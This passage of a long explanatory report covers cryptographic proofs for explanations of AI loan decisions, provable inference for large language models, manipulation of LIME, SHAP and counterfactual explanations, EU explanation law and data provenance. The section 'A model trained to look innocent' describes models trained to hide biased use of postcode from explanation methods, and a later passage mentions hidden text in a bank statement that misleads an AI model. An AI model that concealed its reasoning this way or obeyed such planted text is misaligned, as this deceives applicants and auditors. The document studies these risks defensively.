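The sampling method mattered more with BorderLIME, where bell-curve sampling was clearly better. Sampling evenly could match it on the census and German data, but only with three times as many points. BorderLIME was at least as faithful as ordinary LIME, and sometimes more so. Increasing the number of variations from 300 to 5,000 made all the explanations more faithful, and BorderLIME then consistently beat ordinary LIME on the neural networks. For a practical system, the team favours bell-curve sampling without distance weights.

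However, the test can give a perfect score to an explanation that gives the applicant no information. If the lender refuses everyone with a record near hers, an explanation that ignores all her features and always predicts "refuse" will agree with the model every time. This may have hidden some of the advantage of BorderLIME, which was designed for these cases.

### What the theorem guarantees

ExpProof proves that an applicant who receives a valid proof can be confident that the committed model made the prediction and that the lender computed the LIME explanation correctly. She learns nothing about the model's weights beyond what the prediction and explanation reveal. These guarantees come from Halo2, the proof system that ezkl uses.

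The explanation itself may reveal a lot about the lender's model. If the model is a simple linear formula, LIME's weights will be close to the formula's own, and the lender will have revealed most of what it wanted to keep secret.

ExpProof deals with each of the explanation's five inputs differently:

| Input | How ExpProof handles it |
|---|---|
| Model | The lender commits to the weights in advance |
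| Applicant's record | Public to the applicant, who can compare it with her own documents |
| Reference data | ExpProof uses none; it adds random shifts to the applicant's record |
| Random draws | The lender and the applicant each contribute a number |
| Settings | Public, and assumed to be honest |

Without reference data, the lender can't choose a convenient comparison group. But random shifts can produce records that could never exist. If a late payment counts as 1 and no late payment as 0, some variations may have a value of 1.2. The explanation then depends partly on how the model treats these impossible records.

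The guarantee also depends on the circuit. Circuits use remainders, as in the earlier example. If the divisor were 101, scores of 620 and 721 would look identical, because both leave 14. Solberg warns that a careless circuit would let a prover change the calculation and still pass. Sable prevents this by proving that no number exceeds its divisor, which is about 2.1 billion. An applicant can't be expected to find such mistakes, so she must rely on experts who have read the circuit, much as she would rely on whoever approved the program in a TEE.

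ExpProof's commitments also need a one-time setup based on a secret number that must be deleted afterward. Anyone who kept a copy could forge proofs, so the lender shouldn't run the setup alone. One solution is to have many people contribute to the secret. The setup is then safe as long as at least one of them deletes their part. Sable uses hashes instead and has no such secret.

Proved explanations could also help auditors who use methods like XAudit's, which are quick only if the auditor can trust the provider's answers. But those methods rely on counterfactuals and paths through decision trees, so someone would first have to build circuits for them.

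### SHAP and gradients

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a zero-knowledge proof of SHAP values for a person's features. Two papers have titles that suggest this, but they do something else. *Verified SHAP* (2026) calculates guaranteed upper and lower bounds on a neural network's SHAP values. This helps someone who has the network, but not an applicant without it. *ZK-Value* (2026) uses zero-knowledge proofs to value training data.

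The main obstacle for SHAP is probably the number of predictions to prove. If a lender tried 300 combinations of known features and filled in the other features from 100 people in the reference data, it would have to prove 30,000 predictions instead of LIME's 301. The last step should be no harder than it is for LIME, since the general-purpose version of SHAP also fits a weighted linear model. For a simple scorecard, where each SHAP value is a weight times a difference, the proof would need only a few multiplications.

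There also seems to be no such proof for explanations based on gradients, which measure how much the output changes when each input changes slightly. In *Cognitive oracles*, Esposito, Bruschi and Sciuto (2026) avoided gradients because proving them takes a lot of computation. Their system checks satellite photographs to decide whether a landowner has kept enough trees to earn carbon credits. If the landowner disputes the result, a jury can ask for a heat map that explains it.

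One paper proved an explanation made with Score-CAM, a method that covers up parts of the image and measures how the network's score changes. Score-CAM needs only ordinary predictions from the network. The network in the paper had 463 weights, which is very few for a neural network.

The masks that cover up the image come from inside the network, but the system calculates them outside the proof and publishes their hash. The hash shows that the masks haven't changed since it was published, but not that the network produced them.

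### Proofs for large language models

Researchers have made much more progress on proving predictions than on proving explanations. According to Solberg, an earlier system called zkLLM handled language models with up to 13 billion weights. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reached 70 billion with Meta's Llama 2, although only in a single run. Its method proves only a sample of the model's layers. If a provider tampered with one of 80 layers and the sample included eight, the chance of catching it would be one in ten.

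The largest model whose predictions have been proved so far is Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion weights. Anthropic proved them with FlashProve, a prototype that it released as open-source software in November 2026. Maverick uses only about 16 billion of its weights for each token (a word or part of a word), which reduces the work of proving its predictions. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the example of a service that secretly substitutes a different model to save money. The user could check which model had answered by using FlashProve.

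FlashProve keeps the weights secret, but by default each proof covers only one token. It can also check every token in a stored reply with a looser test. Neither option shows that the provider followed the random process it promised for choosing words, and a reply that the provider cut short still passes. Anthropic's team used the proof checker Lean to confirm that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. They tested the software that runs the protocol but did not formally verify it.

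Solberg's own system, Sable, proves a whole reply, including the random choice of words and the point where the model stopped. It can handle 16,384 tokens at once, compared with FlashProve's 1,024. The largest model it has proved, Qwen2.5-32B, has about 32 billion weights. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge and would reveal a secret model after about 20,000 uses, so for now it suits models whose weights are already public.

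FlashProve's commitment can safely support at most 688,127 batches of proofs. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) removes this limit by hiding the weights with new random values in every proof.

Both systems replace the model's usual decimal arithmetic with whole numbers. Decimal results can vary slightly with the order in which a chip adds numbers, and one small difference can change a word and everything after it. A provider therefore has to give its users the whole-number version of the model, which is somewhat less accurate. Similarly, if rounding changes someone's score from 620 to 619, a lender using ExpProof must treat 619 as the real score, or the proof will describe a different model from the one that made the decision.

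In September 2026, *Beyond Training* found that none of the four AI vendors it studied offered zero-knowledge proofs. FlashProve is still a prototype, with an overhead of 70 to 95 times, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). To prove a LIME explanation of a language model's decision, a lender would need hundreds of these proofs for each applicant.

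### A model trained to look innocent

Yadav and colleagues say ExpProof can't detect a model trained to give misleading explanations. Ordinary training rewards accurate predictions, but a dishonest lender can add a penalty whenever the explanation gives too much weight to, say, postcode. The model then learns to make biased decisions with explanations that look harmless. If the lender commits to this model, every proof will still be valid.

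For example, the model could use postcode only when a record looks real. It would penalise the applicant for her postcode but ignore postcode in the odd variations that LIME creates, such as someone with 1.2 late payments. LIME's explanation would then show postcode having almost no effect. The jointly chosen random numbers wouldn't help, since nearly any set of variations would give the same result.

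Proofs of training might help to rule out such models. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) builds them for XGBoost, a popular kind of decision-tree model for data in tables, and *zkLLMPoT* (2026) builds them for language models.

The lender could also prove how closely LIME's linear model matched the real one on the sampled points, which Ribeiro and colleagues wanted users to see. This would add little to the proof, because ExpProof already covers both models' outputs on those points. The score would warn applicants when an explanation was a poor fit. But a biased model that shows no bias on the sampled points could still get an excellent score, because the score uses the same points. To find the bias, an auditor would have to test the model on realistic records or examine the model itself.

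## The case for inspecting the model instead

A lender can prove every step of an explanation and still mislead the applicant, because it may have trained its model to appear fair or picked the explanation method that best served its own interests. Some researchers therefore think proofs address the wrong problem. They want someone with legal authority to examine the model itself, or lenders to use models simple enough for people to read.

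Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, set out this argument in detail. "Post-hoc" explanations are those that separate software computes after the decision, as LIME and SHAP do. (One of the team, Ulrike von Luxburg, later co-wrote *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*.)

### Opposing interests

Explanations work best when the people giving and receiving them want the same thing. A company that builds software for spotting skin cancer wants doctors to understand it, and an engineer fixing a model wants to find the fault. A bank and an applicant it has refused a loan have conflicting interests, because the applicant may use the explanation against the bank.

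According to Bordt and colleagues, people want explanations either to judge whether a system deserves their trust or to do something, such as challenge the decision or improve their chances next time. A false explanation is no use for either. Human experts have some reason to be truthful if they will deal with the same people again, since those people will trust them less after a false explanation. This reason is weaker for a lender, because a loan applicant may deal with it only once.

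Bordt and colleagues argue that there is no single true reason for a complicated model's decision. If they are right, a court can't solve the problem by ordering the lender to give the true reason. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual methods each measure something different. An examiner can reject a method whose results don't depend on the model at all, but if two methods are both sensible, nothing in the model shows which is more correct.

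The team tested the provider's choices on public datasets. For one person in US census data, SHAP gave a lot of weight to age, while a counterfactual method pointed mainly to capital gains. On the German Credit data, a common type of complex model allowed more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each customer. Changing the reference data could shift almost all the weight from one feature to another, much as it did for our loan applicant.

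The lender also chooses the model, and that choice can change the explanation. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest made the same prediction 94% of the time, but their SHAP explanations could differ even for a patient with matching predictions. On the German Credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another of similar accuracy.

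Commitments and proofs don't stop a lender from choosing a model for its explanations. The lender could train ten equally good models, look at the explanations each would give, and commit to the one with the most convenient explanations before the first applicant arrived. Every later proof would be valid, and an examiner would find it hard to object because the lender could point to the model's accuracy.

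SHAP explanations of a breast-cancer model with 96% accuracy looked much like those of a model trained on random answers, which had 36% accuracy. However, much of the paper's evidence consists of charts for individual cases, which show that large differences occur but not how often.

### Eight answers for one applicant

Researchers call this the *disagreement problem*: different methods, or different runs of the same method, explain one decision in different ways. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, illustrate it with a refused applicant from the Australian Credit dataset, which has 14 features. They ran nine counterfactual programs (their text says ten, but their table lists nine), and eight found an answer. Here are some of the results:

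| Program | What would have to change for approval |
|---|---|
| SEDC | Bank account |
| DiCE | Other investments |
| CBR | Bank account and residence time |
| NICE, "sparse" version | Residence time, job status, employment time and savings account |
| WIT | All 14 features, including sex |
| GeCo | No answer found |

Goethals and colleagues conclude that a provider can get any feature into the explanation by switching programs. Their example is weaker than it sounds, because sex and three other features appear only in WIT's answer, which changes every feature. CBR's answer also includes residence time, although SEDC's answer shows that changing the bank account was enough. A regulator could rule out both answers by banning unnecessary changes. But the answers from SEDC and DiCE would still be allowed, and the lender could truthfully send either one, even though they share no features.

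A provider can exploit the disagreement by switching methods, adjusting a method's settings, or rerunning a method that involves chance until it gives a convenient answer. Switching methods between applicants is the riskiest for the provider, because people may notice that one applicant received a chart of scores and another a counterfactual. A lender might do this to discriminate, to avoid blame for a poor model, or to make more money.

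All these explanations are technically correct, so the lender could prove that it computed any of them correctly. Goethals and colleagues note that researchers have also built biased models whose LIME and SHAP explanations look harmless.

Part of the problem can be solved simply by making a lender commit to one method, its settings and its reference data before anyone applies. The lender then can't change them for each applicant to get the explanation it wants. A regulator could even prescribe them. Bordt and colleagues see no principled way to choose among the sensible options, but a rule doesn't have to be the only reasonable one to remove the lender's discretion. Accounting standards, for example, often require one of several defensible ways to value an asset. The lender would still choose the model, though, and could pick one that looks good under the prescribed method.

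### Testing the model directly

To check an explanation, an examiner must at least be able to submit made-up records and see the model's decisions. Bordt and colleagues point out that an examiner who can do this can also test the model for discrimination directly, using records that the lender did not choose. They say the examiner is therefore "well-advised to simply ignore the explanations".

An examiner with the source code and training data can find out whether the lender doctored its SHAP software, retrain the model with different settings, and run her own explanation methods. She still can't say which explanation is correct. Bordt and colleagues also warn that such an inspection takes a lot of staff and money, and that repeating the work of a large development team may be impossible in practice.

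Their advice is sound for questions about groups, which Goyal, Cen and Ho found an auditor can answer quite well from the model's outputs alone. It is less convincing for finding out whether a model uses a particular feature, since truthful explanations made this much quicker in the XAudit experiments. Bordt and colleagues dismiss explanations because a provider has no incentive to give revealing ones, but a regulator could prescribe the type of explanation and require a proof of each one.

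A test for discrimination also doesn't explain the decision about the applicant herself. Even if the model treats men and women equally, she may want to know why it refused her and whether an error in her file was the cause.

### Models that people can read

Bordt and colleagues think lenders may have to give up complex models if the law demands a real explanation of every important decision. They cite Cynthia Rudin's 2019 paper *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, which calls for interpretable models instead. The argument for these models is that a simplified account of a complex model has to be wrong somewhere, because an account that was right everywhere would be the model itself. An interpretable model avoids this problem because it doesn't need a separate account.

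Suppose our lender publishes its formula, 700 − 50 × late payment − 60 × credit use. The applicant can work out for herself that she scores 602. She can also see that she would have scored 652 without the late payment, or the required 620 if she had used 50% of her limit instead of 80%.

To do this, she needs only two of the five inputs to an explanation, the model and her record, and not the SHAP software, reference data or random draws. If the letter gives her score as 590, she has evidence of a mistake without needing to find other applicants and compare letters.

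The main objection is that simple models may be less accurate. In experiments by Bordt and colleagues, a complex model classified 76% of the German Credit customers correctly, and logistic regression, which is much easier to read, classified 74% correctly. On the diabetes data, the figures were 74% for the random forest and 71% for the linear model. These datasets are small, and the team did not try to maximize the accuracy of either type of model. For a large lender, two percentage points could be worth a lot of money. Publishing the formula would also let competitors copy it, and applicants could learn to pay off a credit card the day before applying.

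A dishonest lender might be able to manipulate a readable model too. Bordt and colleagues expect this to be harder, but in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested it. Goethals and colleagues had also seen no such manipulation and left the question to future work. The earlier example of the postcode and income models suggests one way to do this. If low earners and residents of a certain postcode are largely the same people, a lender that wants to exclude the postcode can publish a scorecard that penalises low income. Applicants would read the formula correctly without learning that the lender chose it to exclude the postcode.

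### What EU law lets an applicant demand

When Bordt and colleagues wrote their paper, it was unclear whether the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gave people a right to an explanation. They expected that the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, would have to decide. It did so in 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22).

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet, a firm that assesses people's credit, had automatically rated her as not creditworthy. When CK asked for an explanation, the firm told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight, but refused to say more because of its trade secrets. But the score and other information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

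A court in Vienna appointed an expert, who said the firm should give CK at least:

- the personal data it had used, such as her address and date of birth
- the formula behind her score
- the value it had given her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted the firm to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. She could then check whether the rest of the information was accurate.

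The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is short and clear. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. Our lender could do this by telling the applicant that she would have passed with no late payment, or with 50% credit use. That statement doesn't depend on any reference data. With more features, however, the lender would again have many such statements to choose from.

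The word "actually" means that if CK's real rating differed from the one Dun & Bradstreet described to her, the firm has to explain how it arrived at the real one. A lender that explains a different model from the one it used is therefore breaking the law, even if it does the calculation carefully.

But the Court did not require an explanation detailed enough for the recipient to check. The Vienna court had asked about this, warning that companies could otherwise provide false information. The judgment does let people check one input, the personal data about them. CK can use the general right of access to see her data and make sure they are correct, and a separate right to have mistakes corrected.

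A company can't use trade secrets as a blanket reason to refuse. It has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same rule applies to other people's data, which the expert's list might reveal. The GDPR lets data protection authorities demand any information they need for their work and requires their staff to keep it confidential, even after they leave.

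An Austrian court first ruled in CK's favour in October 2019. The Court of Justice gave its answer in February 2025, and the case then had to go back to Vienna. After more than five years, an inspector might have trouble finding the model that made the decision, unless somebody had kept a reliable record of it.

### The AI Act after the Digital Omnibus

The EU's AI Act adds rules for "high-risk" systems. According to Leaseurope, a trade federation for leasing companies, these include systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The three provisions most relevant to explanations are *Article 12*, *Article 15* and *Article 86*, which the European Commission's website reproduces. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed two of them, so those two do not apply yet.

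| Article | What it requires | Start date for credit scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system can log events automatically throughout its life | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| 15 | Suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| 86 | A clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 |

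The Omnibus postponed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain Articles 12 and 15. Article 86 is in Chapter IX and should already apply, because the general start date of 2 August 2026 did not change, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are in one of the postponed sections, so it is unclear whether a loan applicant can rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

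Even then, many lenders may be exempt, because the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use by the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption covers the whole Act except its list of banned practices, so it seems to limit Article 86 as well.

None of the three articles does much to stop a lender from falsifying its own inputs. A lender can edit ordinary logs, so Article 12 would help an inspector more if lenders also had to sign the logs and send the hashes to someone else. Article 15 calls for protection against attacks such as tampering with the training data or the model, which is useful against hackers, but the applicant is worried about the lender. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find legal shortcomings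 in Article 15 even for its intended purpose.

Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The consumer organisation BEUC takes this to mean that Article 86 doesn't apply when the GDPR's right does. In *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC asks for guidelines that would make explanations detailed enough to reveal violations, which people could then report to a regulator. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, published an opinion piece arguing that Article 86 may have little practical effect alongside the GDPR. Article 86 could still matter when a loan officer makes the final decision using an AI score, because the GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover only decisions that a computer makes alone.

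The Act also supports inspection more directly. The amended Article 77 lets bodies that enforce anti-discrimination law obtain the documents that the Act requires companies to keep. These bodies ask the authority that supervises AI products, which can demand the documents from the company.

### Is it the right model?

An inspector who asks for a lender's model receives a file, and needs to know whether the lender used that file to make the decision. This mattered in CK's case because what Dun & Bradstreet told her did not fit the rating that had lost her the contract. The expert's list of scores might have helped, but the firm would have written it, so someone would have had to compare it with the scores that phone companies and other clients received at the time.

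Suppose an inspector visits our lender in March 2027, a year after it refused the applicant. The lender has replaced its model twice since then. It hands over the model that penalises low income, although it assessed the applicant with the one that penalises her postcode.

Unlike an outside auditor, an inspector can arrive without warning, copy the model from the computer that is making decisions that day, read emails and question employees. But a copy made in March 2027 only shows what the lender uses at that time, and emails may not identify the exact version that scored someone a year earlier.

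If the lender committed to its model before the decision, the inspector can check the model file against the commitment. But as with signed records, if the postcode and income models give every applicant the same score, neither this check nor a rerun of old cases can show which one ran. To find out, she needs an attestation or a zero-knowledge proof from the time of the decision, or an employee willing to tell her.

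Inspection and proof therefore work well together. An inspector could spend a month on one model, test it on realistic records, look for signs that the lender trained it to hide something, and approve the file whose hash begins 4f0c. Every refusal letter could then come with an attestation or proof that model 4f0c produced the score. This would spare applicants from judging the model and the inspector from looking at 50,000 letters. If the lender changed the model after the inspection, the hash in the letters would no longer match the approved one.

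ExpProof describes its work as "complementary and necessary", which seems fair. Better explanation methods and stricter inspections do little for an applicant if the lender can run something else when she applies, and a proof does just as little for her if the lender proves a worthless explanation.

### Who is allowed to see the model

A court or data protection authority may see the lender's secrets, so it doesn't need a zero-knowledge proof of the calculation. Once the lender hands over its files, an inspector can check them against the earlier commitments and run the explanation software again. This works even for SHAP, which zero-knowledge proofs don't seem to cover yet. The lender still has to take its random seed from a source it doesn't control, and the inspector can check that too.

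Proofs that preserve secrecy are more useful to people who have no right to see the model. Most applicants will never go to court, and an authority can investigate only a few of their complaints. A proof sent with the letter would let an applicant, or a consumer group acting for her, check the calculation immediately. Proofs would also be useful in countries where no authority can demand the model, and to firms that sell scoring models abroad and don't trust a foreign government with them.

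Zero-knowledge proofs could also be useful after an inspection. Under the Court of Justice's ruling, an authority may decide that CK can have an explanation but not the formula behind it. She would then have to trust that the explanation matches the hidden formula. The authority could confirm this itself, or Dun & Bradstreet could give her a zero-knowledge proof, provided the company had committed to the formula when it scored her.

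## Proving where the data came from

Suppose the loan applicant earns $54,000 a year, but someone at the lender types 45,000 into her record. The lender can sign that record, run its model in a TEE and attach a zero-knowledge proof to the letter, and all the checks will still pass.

The toy hash from the Merkle tree example shows why. If we split 54,000 into 54 and 0, the hash is the last two digits of 3 × 54 + 7 × 0 = 162, so 62. For 45,000 it is the last two digits of 135, so 35. An auditor who hashes the lender's file a year later will get 35 again, so the hash will match even though the income in the file is false.

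Researchers disagree about how far back a proof should reach. Yadav and colleagues start from the record itself, and assume in their formal description of ExpProof that the customer supplies it. This makes sense for someone who uploads her own data, since she knows what she sent. But the lender learned of our applicant's late payment from a credit bureau, and may have added other details from its own files. Allen and colleagues want to trace such data to the website it came from. Others go back to the model's training data.

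No proof can trace data all the way back, because every record begins with a person typing something or a device measuring something. The proof can sensibly stop at someone who has nothing to gain from misleading the applicant about this decision. For the late payment, that is more likely to be the bureau than the lender, although the bureau may want to hide its own mistakes.

### Signing at the source

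The simplest solution is for the bureau to sign its report before the lender receives it. The lender's explanation program can then check the signature, either inside a TEE or as a step in a zero-knowledge proof, and explain the record only if the signature is valid. A bank could also sign its statements, and a camera or medical scanner could sign its images.

The bureau's signature needs to cover the applicant's identity and the date as well as the words "one late payment, March". Otherwise the lender could use another customer's report or an old one. The bureau should also sign the report as a whole, so that the lender can't leave out a later page that corrects the mistake.

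The main problem is that most organisations don't sign the data they show to their customers. Allen and colleagues point out that a hospital could sign a patient record to prove it was authentic, but would need more than an ordinary web server to do so. They therefore look at ways to prove where data came from without the source's help.

### Proofs that data came from a named website

When the applicant logs in to her bank, a protocol called TLS protects the connection and lets her browser check that the page came from the bank. But TLS doesn't give her any evidence to show the lender, because her browser and the bank share the key that protects the page, and she could use that key to make a false page.

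In a toy version, a bank and a loan applicant share the key 17. The bank sends her a page with her yearly salary in thousands of dollars, 54, and a check number. It calculates the check number by multiplying the salary by the key, dividing by 101 and keeping the remainder. Since 17 × 54 = 918, the check number is 9. Her browser does the same calculation and accepts the page. But she also knows the key, so she can work out that a salary of 84 would need the check number 14. If she sends the lender 84 and 14, the lender can't tell that the bank never sent them.

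A system called DECO solves this by splitting her copy of the key. She gets 5, and an independent service called an *oracle* gets 12. The bank still has the whole key and doesn't notice any difference. She and the oracle can talk to the bank together using *two-party computation*, which lets two people calculate with numbers that they keep secret from each other. When the bank sends 54 and 9, she commits to both numbers before she learns the oracle's part of the key. She couldn't have prepared 84 and 14, because she didn't know that the key was 17. (In the toy version she could work it out from the 54 and the 9, which real encryption prevents.)

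She can then use a zero-knowledge proof to reveal only part of the page. In an example from Allen and colleagues, a borrower proves that her credit score on her bank's website is over 700 without revealing her social security number or past addresses.

There are two other ways to build an oracle. In one, a program inside a TEE logs in with the user's encrypted password, fetches the page and attests to what it found. In the other, the oracle passes messages between the user and the website, so it has its own copy of the encrypted page. The second method is simpler and faster than DECO's split key, but someone who can redirect internet traffic may be able to fool the oracle. Allen and colleagues recommend the split key when a lot is at stake, and a TEE for heavy calculations such as running an AI model. Companies already offer all three kinds of oracle.

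Lenders have their own reasons to want such proofs. Borrowers usually upload documents they have downloaded or photographed, which makes forgery easy. Allen and colleagues show a bank statement with hidden text that makes an AI model misread the borrower's savings, although a loan officer would see nothing wrong. If the lender accepted only data that came through an oracle, the borrower would have fewer chances to do this. How many fewer is an open question, and Allen and colleagues call for ways to measure it.

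The same tools could protect an applicant from a lender, although Allen and colleagues don't discuss this. The lender could prove that the bureau's website showed a late payment on the day of the decision. If the late payment was to the lender itself, the applicant could prove that her bank's website shows the money leaving her account on time, which would be better evidence than a screenshot.

An oracle proves only what a website showed. In an example from Allen and colleagues, an oracle can confirm that a report came from a weather site but not that it is raining. An oracle also can't detect what the user left out. A borrower with two bank accounts could prove the balance of one and never mention the debts in the other.

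### Signed photographs and the Nikon episode

Many AI systems make decisions from images. For example, an insurer might use one to assess damage to a car. C2PA, an open standard published by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, is the most widely adopted system for signing images at the source. A C2PA camera signs each photograph as it takes it, and compatible editing software adds a signed record of later changes. Canon (2026) announced that it would start offering its version in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in May 2026, initially for news organisations.

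Nikon's first attempt at C2PA signing, released on 27 August 2025 in new software for its Z6III camera, had a security flaw. According to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*, a photographer named Adam Horshack soon found that people could use the camera's multiple-exposure function, which combines several pictures into one, to get a genuine Nikon signature on a picture that shouldn't have one.

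PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) quotes an email in which Nikon told users that it had confirmed the fault on 4 September and suspended the service. Nikon then said it would revoke every C2PA certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. The service was still off nearly a year later, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026).

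The signatures were mathematically valid, and the fault was in the camera's rules for what to sign. A credit bureau could have the same problem if someone used a hacked employee account to add late payments to a customer's file.

Revoking the certificates also hurt honest users, because a signature from a revoked Nikon certificate is now weak evidence, even on a genuine photograph. Trusted timestamps, which Canon's system includes, can help if a fault appears at a known date, because signatures made before that date can still be trusted. But Nikon had no earlier signatures, because the Z6III was its first product with the service.

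Revoking a certificate works only if the people checking signatures find out about it. heise online's *Photo news* reports that some websites for checking C2PA images kept accepting the falsified pictures. Like PetaPixel, it reports that Nikon couldn't solve the problem alone. If a bureau revoked its signing key, every lender, auditor and consumer group with software for checking refusal letters would need to know.

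Even a camera that works properly can sign a misleading picture. Allen and colleagues point out that someone can display an AI-generated image on a good screen and photograph it with a C2PA camera. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* uses 3D information to check whether the camera photographed a real object or a flat screen. That would catch an insurance customer who photographs a picture of a dent, but not one who photographs a dent in someone else's car.

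### Choosing the reference data

Methods such as SHAP compare the applicant with reference examples, which the lender also supplies. In experiments by Laberge and colleagues, a provider that chose which reference examples to share could cut a sensitive feature's apparent importance by up to 90% and still pass the auditor's statistical tests.

A possible remedy is to make the lender commit to its whole dataset and let both sides determine which examples SHAP uses. ExpProof already combines random numbers from the lender and the applicant to generate LIME's variations. Applying the idea to reference data is an inference from that design, which has no reference data of its own. It could work like this:

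1. Before anyone applies, the lender puts all its past applications in a Merkle tree. It publishes the root and the number of records, and commits to a random number.
2. After a refusal, the applicant or a regulator supplies a second random number.
3. The sum of the two numbers determines which 100 records SHAP will use.
4. The lender computes the explanation and shows an auditor that those 100 records are in the tree.

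With 10,000 past applications, the auditor needs 14 hashes to check each record, or at most 1,400 for a sample of 100. Common SHAP software also samples 100 records by default when a dataset is larger than that. If the applicant wants to check the sample herself, the lender will need a zero-knowledge proof, because the records contain other people's financial information.

A random sample makes the explanation slightly uncertain. If 20% of the people in the full dataset had a late payment, the share in a fair sample of 100 will usually be between 12% and 28%. The late payment's contribution to our applicant's score will then be between −44 and −36, instead of exactly −40. The lender could change it much more, to −5, by choosing a group in which 90% had a late payment. A lender with a simple scoring formula could avoid the sampling uncertainty by using every record.

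But the remedy doesn't show whether the dataset is representative. The lender could commit to a file in which 90% of people had a late payment, and a fair draw from it would still produce a misleading sample.

One way the lender could make such a file from 10,000 real applications, 2,000 of which had a late payment, is to delete 7,778 of the others, leaving 2,222 records. Applicants could detect this if each got a signed receipt and later checked whether their record was in the tree. If three randomly chosen applicants checked, the chance that all three would find their records is about 1%.

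The lender could also keep all 10,000 records and invent 70,000 people with late payments. Receipts wouldn't expose this, since every real applicant would still find their record. The auditor would need to check each record for the bureau's signature, or compare the number of records with the number of applications the lender reported to its regulator. Or a standards body could supply the dataset and certify its hash, as with Laminator's outside certificates.

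Even a complete and genuine file may cover the wrong comparison group. People who apply to a lender known for accepting poor credit will have more late payments than borrowers in general. Choosing the right group is a job for a regulator, and cryptography can't help with it.

### Explanations that name training examples

Some explanations use *data attribution*, which traces a model's output to particular examples in its training data. For instance, a lender might say that its model refused an applicant mainly because of what it had learned from ten past customers. The training data is then a direct input to the explanation.

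The most thorough methods involve retraining the model many times on random parts of the training data and measuring how its output changes. In *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution*, Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel mention a project that trained three million small neural networks for this purpose. Hardly any regulator could repeat that, so the researchers ask how someone who can retrain the model only a few times could check the results.

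Suppose two banks, A and B, sold our lender extra training data. The lender has agreed to pay them according to how much their data influence its scores. It retrains its model with and without each bank's data and notes how far the applicant's score is above or below 600. It then gives each bank an attribution score, which it adds when the bank's data are included and subtracts when they are left out. The best scores are 4 for A and 2 for B:

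| Training data included | Applicant's score, minus 600 | Prediction from 4 and 2 | Prediction from 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Only A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Only B | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| Neither | −5 | −6 | −3 |
| Average squared error | | 1 | 6 |

If the lender pays $1,000 per point, it owes the banks $6,000. It can save $3,000 by halving both scores. The checker could retrain the model a few times and measure how well the scores predict the results, but if it accepts any error up to 10, the halved scores pass. With a stricter limit, the checker might reject an honest lender, because for some models even the best possible scores give a large error.

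Karchmer and colleagues therefore compare the error with the lowest possible error. In the example, the halved scores have an error of 6 when 1 is possible, so something is wrong. The difficulty is finding the lowest possible error without first working out the best scores, which would mean repeating all the lender's work.

They do this with a method that Saunshi and colleagues published in 2022. The checker looks at pairs of models trained on related selections of data, multiplies their two outputs and averages the results over many pairs. A number $\rho$ describes how closely the selections are related. At $\rho = 1$ they are identical, and at $\rho = 0$ they have nothing to do with each other. At $\rho = 0.5$, if each bank's data are included half the time, each bank has a 75% chance of the same treatment in both. With two banks, the average product is

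$$h(\rho) = B_0 + B_1\rho + B_2\rho^2$$

where $B_0$ comes from the average output, $B_1$ from the banks' separate effects and $B_2$ from their combined effect. In our example, $h(0) = 0$, $h(0.5) = 10.25$ and $h(1) = 21$. The only values that fit are $B_0 = 0$, $B_1 = 20$ and $B_2 = 1$. Separate scores for A and B can't capture a combined effect, so the lowest possible error is 1.

With thousands of training examples, the formula has many more terms. But when $\rho$ is small, the later terms hardly matter, so the checker can estimate $B_0$ and $B_1$ from a few small values of $\rho$ and subtract them from $h(1)$. The number of models needed doesn't depend on the number of training examples.

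### A check in two messages

The method still needs a lot of models, so the checker gets the lender to train most of them. The protocol of Karchmer and colleagues uses only two messages:

1. The checker sends the lender a list of random selections of the training data, with a random seed for training a model on each. It secretly marks some of them for spot checks.
2. The lender trains all these models, and sends them to the checker with its attribution scores.

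The checker then retrains the marked models and rejects everything if any of them differ from the lender's. If they match, it uses the lender's models to estimate the lowest possible error. It also trains new models of its own to measure the error of the lender's scores, and rejects the scores if this error is too far above the minimum.

If the lender falsifies many models, the spot checks will probably catch it. A few false models may go undetected, but Karchmer and colleagues prove that so few can't change the estimate by much.

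The permitted gap between the two errors is $\varepsilon$. Ignoring constants and the effect of the chosen confidence level, the work grows as follows:

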